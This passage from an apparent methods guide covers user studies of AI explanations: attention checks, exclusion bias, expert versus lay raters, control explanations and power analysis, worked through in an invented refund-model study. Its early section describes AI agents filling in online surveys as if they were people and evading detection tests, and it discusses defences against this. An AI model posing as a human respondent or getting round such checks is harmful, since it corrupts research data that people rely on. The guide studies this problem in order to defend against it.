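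Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests for detecting AI agents on 211 people in person and on several agents. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and agents often did. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. Online, the failure rate was 6 per cent on Prolific, which is not significantly higher than in person. It was between 9 and 20 per cent on five other platforms and 41 per cent on MTurk. Some of the online failures may have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers.

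*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint on 5,200 respondents, found agents in 11 to 16 per cent of MTurk responses and at most 1 per cent elsewhere. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents. Prolific paid for the study, and Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that outsiders cannot check its detector. In a pilot, the detector flagged none of 124 people, but a test that small could easily miss a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2 per cent. Even so, both studies found that MTurk was by far the worst.

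The most effective of Zhang and colleagues' tests looked for unnatural typing. It flagged 37 per cent of MTurk respondents and none of the people who took part in person. Researchers can use this test in a study of explanations by asking participants to type a reason for their judgement, although this takes participants longer. Instructions visible only to software were also useful, but they might confuse people who use screen readers. Another useful test asked questions that a machine can answer but a person normally can't.

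Reading the answers is an unreliable way to spot AI-generated text. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a test in which people recognised such text only 40 per cent of the time. Response times can mislead too. In the Prolific data for *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, timing patterns led the researchers to suspect bots, but they later accepted that such patterns were not enough to show that bots had taken part.

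None of these defences is permanent. An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance escaped detection every time, though each survey took it 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete, while paying only $1. Detection also works less well when a person helps the agent; with one commercial agent, a third of such responses passed. Supervised video sessions, in which participants answer aloud, are the strongest check, but they take up researchers' time and raise privacy concerns.

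### If the model prefers model-written explanations

Language models often write the explanations that participants judge. If a model also answers in a participant's place, it may rate text like its own more highly, which would bias the comparison towards model-written explanations. The strength of this preference will depend on the model and the task, but even a moderate one matters. Rilla and colleagues warn more generally that models may respond differently from people across experimental conditions.

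Suppose 1,000 participants each choose between a model-written explanation and one from a fixed template. Six hundred are attentive people with no preference on average, 200 are careless people who choose at random, and 200 are language models that pick the model-written text 80 per cent of the time. The model-written text is then chosen 56 per cent of the time. If there were no preference, chance would produce such a result in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

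An ordinary attention check makes this worse. If it removes all the careless people and none of the models, the models' share of the sample rises from a fifth to a quarter, and the model-written text wins 57.5 per cent of the time.

In a prediction test, participants who have to predict what a chatbot will say can ask the chatbot itself. Their accuracy will then be high even without an explanation, so a good explanation can improve it by almost nothing.

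Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can put several language models through the study and record their answers. Suppose the models choose the model-written text 80 per cent of the time and people are split evenly. Every 10 per cent of answers that come from undetected models then adds 3 percentage points to that text's share. The researcher can use this to judge whether a plausible amount of contamination could account for the result. Running the models costs little, but participants may use other models or prompts.

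Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI in surveys. The rating was 2.47 among responses that failed their tests and 1.04 among the rest. MTurk's average was significantly higher than that of people tested in person until the researchers removed the flagged responses. This doesn't prove that the models' answers were biased towards AI, since people who use AI for surveys may sincerely think it acceptable.

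### What attention checks catch

*Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42 per cent of the 139 articles published in a leading psychology journal in 2019 used attention checks to exclude participants. The most direct kind of check is an instruction to select a particular option. Someone who clicks at random on a seven-point scale has a 14 per cent chance of passing one such check and a 2 per cent chance of passing two.

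A person can pass the check by reading that item and still not read an explanation carefully. Many of the MTurk workers who followed the instruction did not recognise the video. Checks can also fail attentive people. Douglas and colleagues cite respondents who gave thoughtful reasons for agreeing with the statement that all their friends were aliens.

Excluding everyone who fails a single attention check can remove people who were paying attention. If attentive people fail each check 3 per cent of the time, independently, then 14 per cent of them will fail at least one of five checks, but fewer than 1 per cent will fail two or more. Allowing one failure, as Douglas and colleagues did, therefore keeps nearly all of them, but it also keeps a few more careless people. Extra checks also lengthen the study and may change how people approach it.

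### How exclusions can create a difference

The timing of a check matters as well as its content. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against dropping participants based on anything the experiment could have affected. In a study of explanations, that includes their results on any check they take after reading an explanation.

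Suppose a researcher randomly gives 100 people a short explanation and 100 a long one, and neither affects how well people predict the AI's outputs. Each group has 50 careful people, who predict 70 per cent of outputs correctly, and 50 hurried people, who predict 50 per cent. If the attention check is a question about the explanation, hurried people can answer it more easily when the explanation is short. Excluding everyone who fails can then leave more hurried people in the short-explanation group, which makes the short explanation look worse than the long one.

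| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people who pass | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hurried people who pass | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Accuracy of everyone | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy of those who pass | 61% | 67% |

After the exclusions, the long explanation appears to be 6 points better, only because more of the hurried people who read it have gone.

The remedy is to check attention before assigning people to an explanation, exclude inattentive people only at that stage, and keep everyone afterwards. Some participants will still stop paying attention later, which makes the measured effect smaller. If an explanation has no effect on a fifth of participants, the average effect shrinks by a fifth, and the study needs about 56 per cent more people to detect it. The smaller figure may still be the right one, because an explanation so dull that people stop reading it will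 have little effect on actual users too.

Sometimes a researcher wants to know the effect on attentive people alone. Simulations in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) show that keeping everyone biases this estimate towards zero, and that keeping only those who passed three imperfect early checks also biases it substantially. The framework's estimator allows for errors in the checks and had almost no bias in these simulations. A researcher who uses it should also report the unadjusted result for everyone.

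### Laypeople and experts

Even attentive participants may lack the knowledge to notice an error. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked 9 AI experts and 11 laypeople to rate explanations of predictions about loans and diabetes. The raters saw 20 dialogues, each with one answer from a fixed template and one from a GPT model, along with the information both answers were based on. The laypeople came from the researchers' personal networks, not a crowdsourcing platform.

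Both groups found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful. They differed on whether the information was accurate, rated from 1 to 5:

| | Template | Language model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, all explanations | 4.54 | 3.82 | < 0.01 |
| Laypeople, all explanations | 3.59 | 3.79 | 0.42 |
| Experts, SHAP explanations | 4.55 | 2.35 | < 0.01 |
| Laypeople, SHAP explanations | 3.91 | 3.29 | 0.09 |

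According to the paper's abstract, laypeople rated the model's answers as more accurate, but that difference could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that experts rated the model's answers lower. The largest gap was for explanations based on SHAP, a method that calculates how much each input variable contributed to a prediction. The model sometimes misread the direction of the bars in a SHAP chart. The difference was clear with 20 expert ratings of each kind of answer, but uncertain with 35 lay ratings.

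When the explanation only had to restate written medical or financial knowledge, the experts rated the language model's answers 4.60 for accuracy and the template's 4.52. They may have recognised the model's style and expected mistakes, but if they had simply distrusted fluent text, they should have rated the model lower on this task too.

The study can't show how experts in general would judge. Agreement on accuracy was close to zero in both groups, even among the three most consistent raters in each, and a technical fault kept some participants from seeing the SHAP charts. The p-values were also calculated as if each person's ratings were independent of one another.

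Expertise helps only with tasks that require it, such as spotting a misread SHAP chart. It made no significant difference in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, because matching photographs takes good eyesight and patience rather than training.

### Knowing the subject instead of using the explanation

Participants' knowledge of the subject can also distort results. Suppose a system predicts diabetes correctly 90 per cent of the time. A doctor who diagnoses the same patients correctly from their records can predict 90 per cent of the system's outputs without any explanation. A layperson might predict 55 per cent without an explanation and 70 per cent with one. The explanation would seem useless for doctors, but they could have improved by at most 10 points.

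The effect of prior knowledge on ratings is harder to see. A doctor may approve an explanation that mentions blood sugar because blood sugar does indicate diabetes, even if the system relied on age. Feustel and colleagues told raters to use only the information on the screen and to count anything else as wrong. This limits the problem, but raters can't forget what they know, and the rule penalises explanations that add something true.

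Hase and Bansal's remedy, choosing cases so that the system is wrong on half of them, also works for doctors. If a system errs 5 per cent of the time, researchers must run it on about 1,000 records with known diagnoses to find 50 mistakes. The main drawback is that participants see a much worse system than they would at work. Researchers should also report baselines and gains separately for experts and laypeople.

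### When a few experts beat a large crowd

Suppose people must say which of two explanations of a system is true, and their errors are independent. If nine experts are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right 98 per cent of the time. If 501 crowd workers are each right 52 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 81 per cent of the time. But if a fluent, false explanation lowers each worker's chance of being right to 45 per cent, the crowd's majority is right about 1 per cent of the time, and a larger crowd would do worse.

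A small expert panel is better than a crowd when a judgement depends on knowledge that crowd workers lack and the researcher has no other way to check the answers. This might be the case when an explanation summarises a SHAP chart or a medical record. But experts can also share a bias, and a small panel can judge only a limited number of explanations, so a comparison of methods may use too few inputs.

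A large crowd is better than experts for measuring how often ordinary users believe a false explanation, because experts would recognize it as false more often and make the rate look too low. If the researcher can check the system directly, as in a prediction test, crowd workers only need to use the explanations, not know which one is true. A researcher who is unsure which group to hire can give a few people from each the same control explanations and compare their sensitivity before paying for the main study.

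## How does a complete study fit together?

The study in this section and its results are invented. A shop uses a language model to approve or refuse refund requests, and researchers want to know whether a new method explains the model's answers more accurately than an old one.

### What result would refute the claim?

Asking people which method they prefer would not answer the question. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, satisfaction was 1.27 standard deviations higher for the written explanations, but that does not show whether they were true of the system.

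The researchers therefore choose a counterfactual prediction test as their main measure, in which people predict the AI's answers to edited versions of each request. They test the claim that people predict more of these answers correctly with the new method's explanations than with the old method's.

The researchers also decide that a gain of less than 6 percentage points would not justify switching methods. If the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain lies entirely above 0, the data support the claim. If it lies entirely below 6, the data rule out a worthwhile gain. An interval from −1 to 8 would neither support the claim nor rule out a worthwhile gain.

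Without such limits, researchers can easily mistake an unclear result for a negative one. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations of energy forecasts on language models standing in for readers. In one task, the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. But the researchers calculated only about a 35 per cent probability that the effect fell within the range they treated as effectively no effect.

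### Crossing accuracy with fluency

The new method's explanations may also be better written than the old one's. To find out how much the writing quality matters, the researchers add a second part to the study. For each request, they write an accurate and an inaccurate explanation themselves, each in a polished and a plain version.

In one request, a customer without a receipt wants to return a kettle after 45 days, and the model refuses. The researchers run the model 30 times on each of two edited requests. When the customer returns the kettle after 20 days, the model approves the refund 28 times. When the customer has a receipt but still waits 45 days, it refuses 29 times. An explanation is therefore accurate if it attributes the refusal to the delay and inaccurate if it attributes it to the missing receipt.

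| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | The model refused this refund because the customer bought the kettle 45 days ago. A receipt would not have changed its answer. | The reason for the refusal of this refund is the 45 days since purchase of the kettle. With a receipt there is the same answer. |
| **Inaccurate** | The model refused this refund because the customer had no receipt. A more recent purchase would not have changed its answer. | The reason for the refusal of this refund is the lack of a receipt. With a more recent purchase there is the same answer. |

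The researchers drop requests on which the model often changes its answer between runs, because nobody could predict those answers reliably. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even someone who always knew the most likely answer of one model, Qwen3-32B, could have achieved only 77.8 per cent of the largest possible gain. But dropping these requests means the results apply only to the model's stable answers.

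A language model can do the polishing quickly, but it can also change the content. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively. The instruction to sound cautious raised the share of refusals to answer from 3.5 to 24 per cent. Newer models still alter meaning when they rewrite. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers, and between 37.5 and 64 per cent of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty. Most of the models increased certainty more often than they reduced it.

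The researchers therefore edit by hand and check the results on people who take no further part:

1. Some readers see one version of each explanation and write down what it says mattered and what it says did not. Polished and plain versions should produce the same answers.
2. Others see the polished and plain versions side by side, in random order, and say which sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues found low agreement on this question (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25), so each pair needs several readers.
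3. A third group rates how easily each version reads, to confirm that the polished ones really are more fluent.

In the study itself, half the participants in this part rate, from 1 to 7, how accurately each explanation describes the reason for the model's answer. The other half predict how the model will answer edited requests. Using separate groups keeps either task from influencing the other.

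| Explanation | Mean rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, polished | 5.8 | 81% |
| Accurate, plain | 4.6 | 79% |
| Inaccurate, polished | 5.4 | 54% |
| Inaccurate, plain | 4.2 | 56% |

Polishing raises the rating by 1.2 points for both accurate explanations (5.8 − 4.6) and inaccurate ones (5.4 − 4.2), while accuracy raises it by only 0.4 in either wording. A polished inaccurate explanation is rated 0.8 points higher than a plain accurate one. Polishing makes no difference to the predictions on average, while accuracy improves them by 25 percentage points. If the new method's explanations get higher ratings than the old method's, better prose could be the whole reason, but it would be much less likely to account for better predictions.

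*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a real experiment with a similar mismatch between ratings and performance. In it, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model gave an explanation but no sources, people rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 if its answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. Their own answers were right 78.2 per cent of the time in the first case and 17.2 per cent in the second. These explanations argued for an answer and did not describe how the model had reached it. Also, most people get these questions wrong, which made the model's errors hard to notice.

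In a real study, wording may affect good and bad explanations differently. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*, tested good and bad explanations of a psychological finding, each with and without an irrelevant sentence about the brain. Among 887 students rating on a scale from −2 to 2, the sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 but barely changed the bad one's (−0.04 to 0.07). However, all the students judged explanations of the same finding. In an online study with 430 people and 18 findings, the brain sentence instead raised ratings, mainly among people with less expertise.

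### Control explanations

The main part of the study compares the two methods' own explanations. It has six groups, and each participant sees only one kind of explanation. People predict 76 per cent of answers correctly with the new method and 70 per cent with the old one. The other four groups are controls:

| Control | What participants read | Correct predictions | What the comparison can rule out |
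|---|---|---|---|
| None | The request and the model's answer | 66% | People would have predicted just as well without an explanation |
| Empty | "The model refused after considering the details of the request" | 66% | Any text at all would have helped |
| Shuffled | The new method's explanation of a different request | 67% | General hints about the model would have helped just as much |
| Known to be correct | The accurate explanations from the researchers' own checks | 80% | The task is too hard for any explanation to help |

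The last control matters most when a new method fails. If people had scored 66 per cent with explanations known to be correct, a score of 66 per cent with the new method would not have shown whether the new method was accurate.

Many studies have only the first control. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies compared explanations with no explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, described the same pattern and tested an alternative with chess puzzles. Some people read empty explanations of recommended moves, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and others read informative ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". People found both kinds equally satisfying but did better on later puzzles after reading the informative ones. Lukassen and colleagues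 also used an empty control and found that their explanations made the language models more confident because text was present, regardless of its content.

When the researchers shuffle explanations, they should swap them only between requests for similar products that received the same answer. Otherwise the mismatch can be obvious, as when an explanation about a kettle appears beside a request about a coat. When Hosking and colleagues paired a text with the wrong input as an attention check, raters marked it down more than 97 per cent of the time.

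A shuffled explanation can also mislead people. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), people who had seen uninformative heat maps scored as low as 48.5 per cent in one comparison, against 58.8 per cent for people who had seen none. A method that beats only its shuffled version may therefore be ahead because the shuffled version lowered people's scores. In the invented study, the shuffled group did about as well as the group without explanations, so this is not a concern.

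### Before the first participant

**Random assignment.** After any attention check, software randomly assigns each person to a group. In the two-by-two part, each person judges 20 requests, five in each version. The researchers make four lists and rotate the versions between them, so that every request appears equally often in each version and nobody sees the same request twice. The order of the requests is random for each person.

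Using separate groups also stops experience with one method from affecting how people treat another. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) showed each of its 85 clinicians several conditions, so it had to limit this effect by randomising the order and repeatedly telling participants that each condition used a different AI model.

**Blinding.** Participants do not know that other groups see other explanations. The editor who polishes the texts does not know which ones are accurate, so cannot take more care with those. The analyst works with groups labelled A to F until the analysis is final.

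A small pilot shows whether people understand the task and which items are too easy to show a gain. For their question-answering study, Kim and colleagues tried 32 questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. They acknowledge that choosing hard questions may limit how far their results generalise.

Researchers can also use a pilot to choose which methods to test. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a program to do the participants' task with different explanations. In one task, both the program and people did far better with explanations from LIME than with any others. But the program scored 99.7 per cent and people only 69.4 per cent, so its scores can help researchers choose methods but not predict how well people will do.

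**Preregistration.** Before collecting data, the researchers post a dated plan in a public archive. They specify the main comparison, the sample size, the rules for excluding people and the statistical model. Six groups can be paired in 15 ways, so even if no explanation had any effect, over a third of such studies would produce at least one significant difference. Because the plan is dated, readers can see that new against old was the main comparison from the start.

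Researchers can depart from a plan if they say so. Väth and colleagues had hoped for 1,000 participants but got usable data from 430. They decided to include people who had not finished, disclosed the change, and showed that the results were much the same without them.

### Requests are a sample too

The researchers want to know how the methods compare on refund requests in general, and the requests in the study are only a sample of those. A mixed-effects model allows for this. It combines fixed effects, such as the average difference between the methods, with random effects, which describe how people and items vary around the average:

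ln[P(correct) / P(wrong)] = β₀ + β₁ × new + person + request + request × new

- "New" is 1 for the new method and 0 for the old one.
- β₁ is the average advantage of the new method. A rise from 70 to 76 per cent corresponds to about 0.3.
- "Person" is how much better or worse than average a participant predicts.
- "Request" is how easy a request is under the old method.
- "Request × new" is how far the new method's advantage on that request differs from the average.

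*Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* describes a similar model that also lets the effect of the condition vary between people. The researchers need a term for this variation in the two-by-two part, where each person sees all four versions.

Suppose the new method is no better on average, but its advantage varies from request to request with a standard deviation of 15 points. In a study with 20 requests, the method will sometimes look better only because those requests happen to suit it. With 84 people per group, an analysis that ignores this variation will find a significant difference about 29 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. With 840 people per group, the figure rises to about 70 per cent, because the extra people make the estimate for those 20 requests more precise and the analysis wrongly treats it as an equally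 precise estimate for all requests.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same pattern in simulated brain-imaging studies. With 64 participants and 16 images or words, allowing for moderate variation between items shrank the standardised effect by 67 per cent on average. With 16 participants and 64 items, the effect shrank by only 17 per cent. They recommend using many items, giving different items to different people, or both.

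The statistical model needs to let the effect of an explanation vary between requests, as well as allow for some requests being easier than others. Kim and colleagues included both people and questions as random effects, but they assumed that an explanation had the same effect on every question. With only 12 questions, that assumption could make the results look more certain than they are. Väth and colleagues let the effects of explanation quality and of the brain sentence vary between items as well as between people.

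### How many people, and how many requests?

The researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 76 and 70 per cent correct, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If every response were independent, each group would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.76 × 0.24 + 0.70 × 0.30] / (0.76 − 0.70)² ≈ 855 responses

Each person makes 20 predictions, and one person's answers tend to resemble one another. If their correlation is 0.05, the number of responses has to grow by this factor:

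1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

Each group then needs 855 × 1.95 / 20 ≈ 84 people.

This calculation still treats the new method's advantage as equal on all requests. If it varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, the variance of the estimated difference grows by 0.15² divided by the number of requests. The table shows the consequences when each person sees 20 requests from the whole set:

| Requests in the study | Chance of detecting the difference with 84 people per group | People per group for an 80% chance |
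|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | No number is enough |
| 50 | 51% | More than 4,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 164 |
| 200 | 71% | 111 |

Writing 100 more requests would let the researchers recruit 53 fewer people for each group. The 15-point figure is an assumption, and a real study would have to estimate it from a pilot. Large variation is plausible, since explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues delivered 6.0 per cent of the possible gain on moral dilemmas and 42.8 per cent on diabetes records.

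Few studies of explanations report a power analysis, which calculates the chance of detecting an effect. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022, and 88.2 per cent gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. Studies that did justify their sample size tended to be larger. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 participants per study, and purely quantitative studies had as few as three.

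A study with small groups can miss useful effects. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had about 25 people per group predict whether a classifier would call hotel reviews genuine or fake. LIME highlights changed accuracy by 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to 5.4. An interval that wide implies that the study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

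Arora and colleagues also had people edit reviews to make the classifier less confident, and the groups did differ on this task. People who had earlier seen highlights and lists of words typical of each class lowered the classifier's confidence by 14.3 points more than the control group. A more sensitive task can therefore reduce the number of participants a study needs, as long as researchers choose the task before they see the results.

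### What to report

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, calls for standard guidelines on reporting user studies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) offers a checklist for planning them, which includes a random-explanation baseline, a pilot and preregistration. A report on a study like the invented one should include:

- the claim, the main measure and the result that would have counted against the claim
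- how the researchers checked which explanations were accurate, and how much the system's answers varied between runs
- an example of every version and control, with the results of the wording checks
- where the participants came from, what they earned, and how the researchers assigned them to groups
- the number of people, items and responses per person, and the calculation behind these numbers
- the rules for excluding people, and how many each rule removed from each group
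- the full statistical model, with all its random effects
- results for every group and every measure, with confidence intervals
- a link to the preregistered plan, and every departure from it
- the materials, individual responses and analysis code
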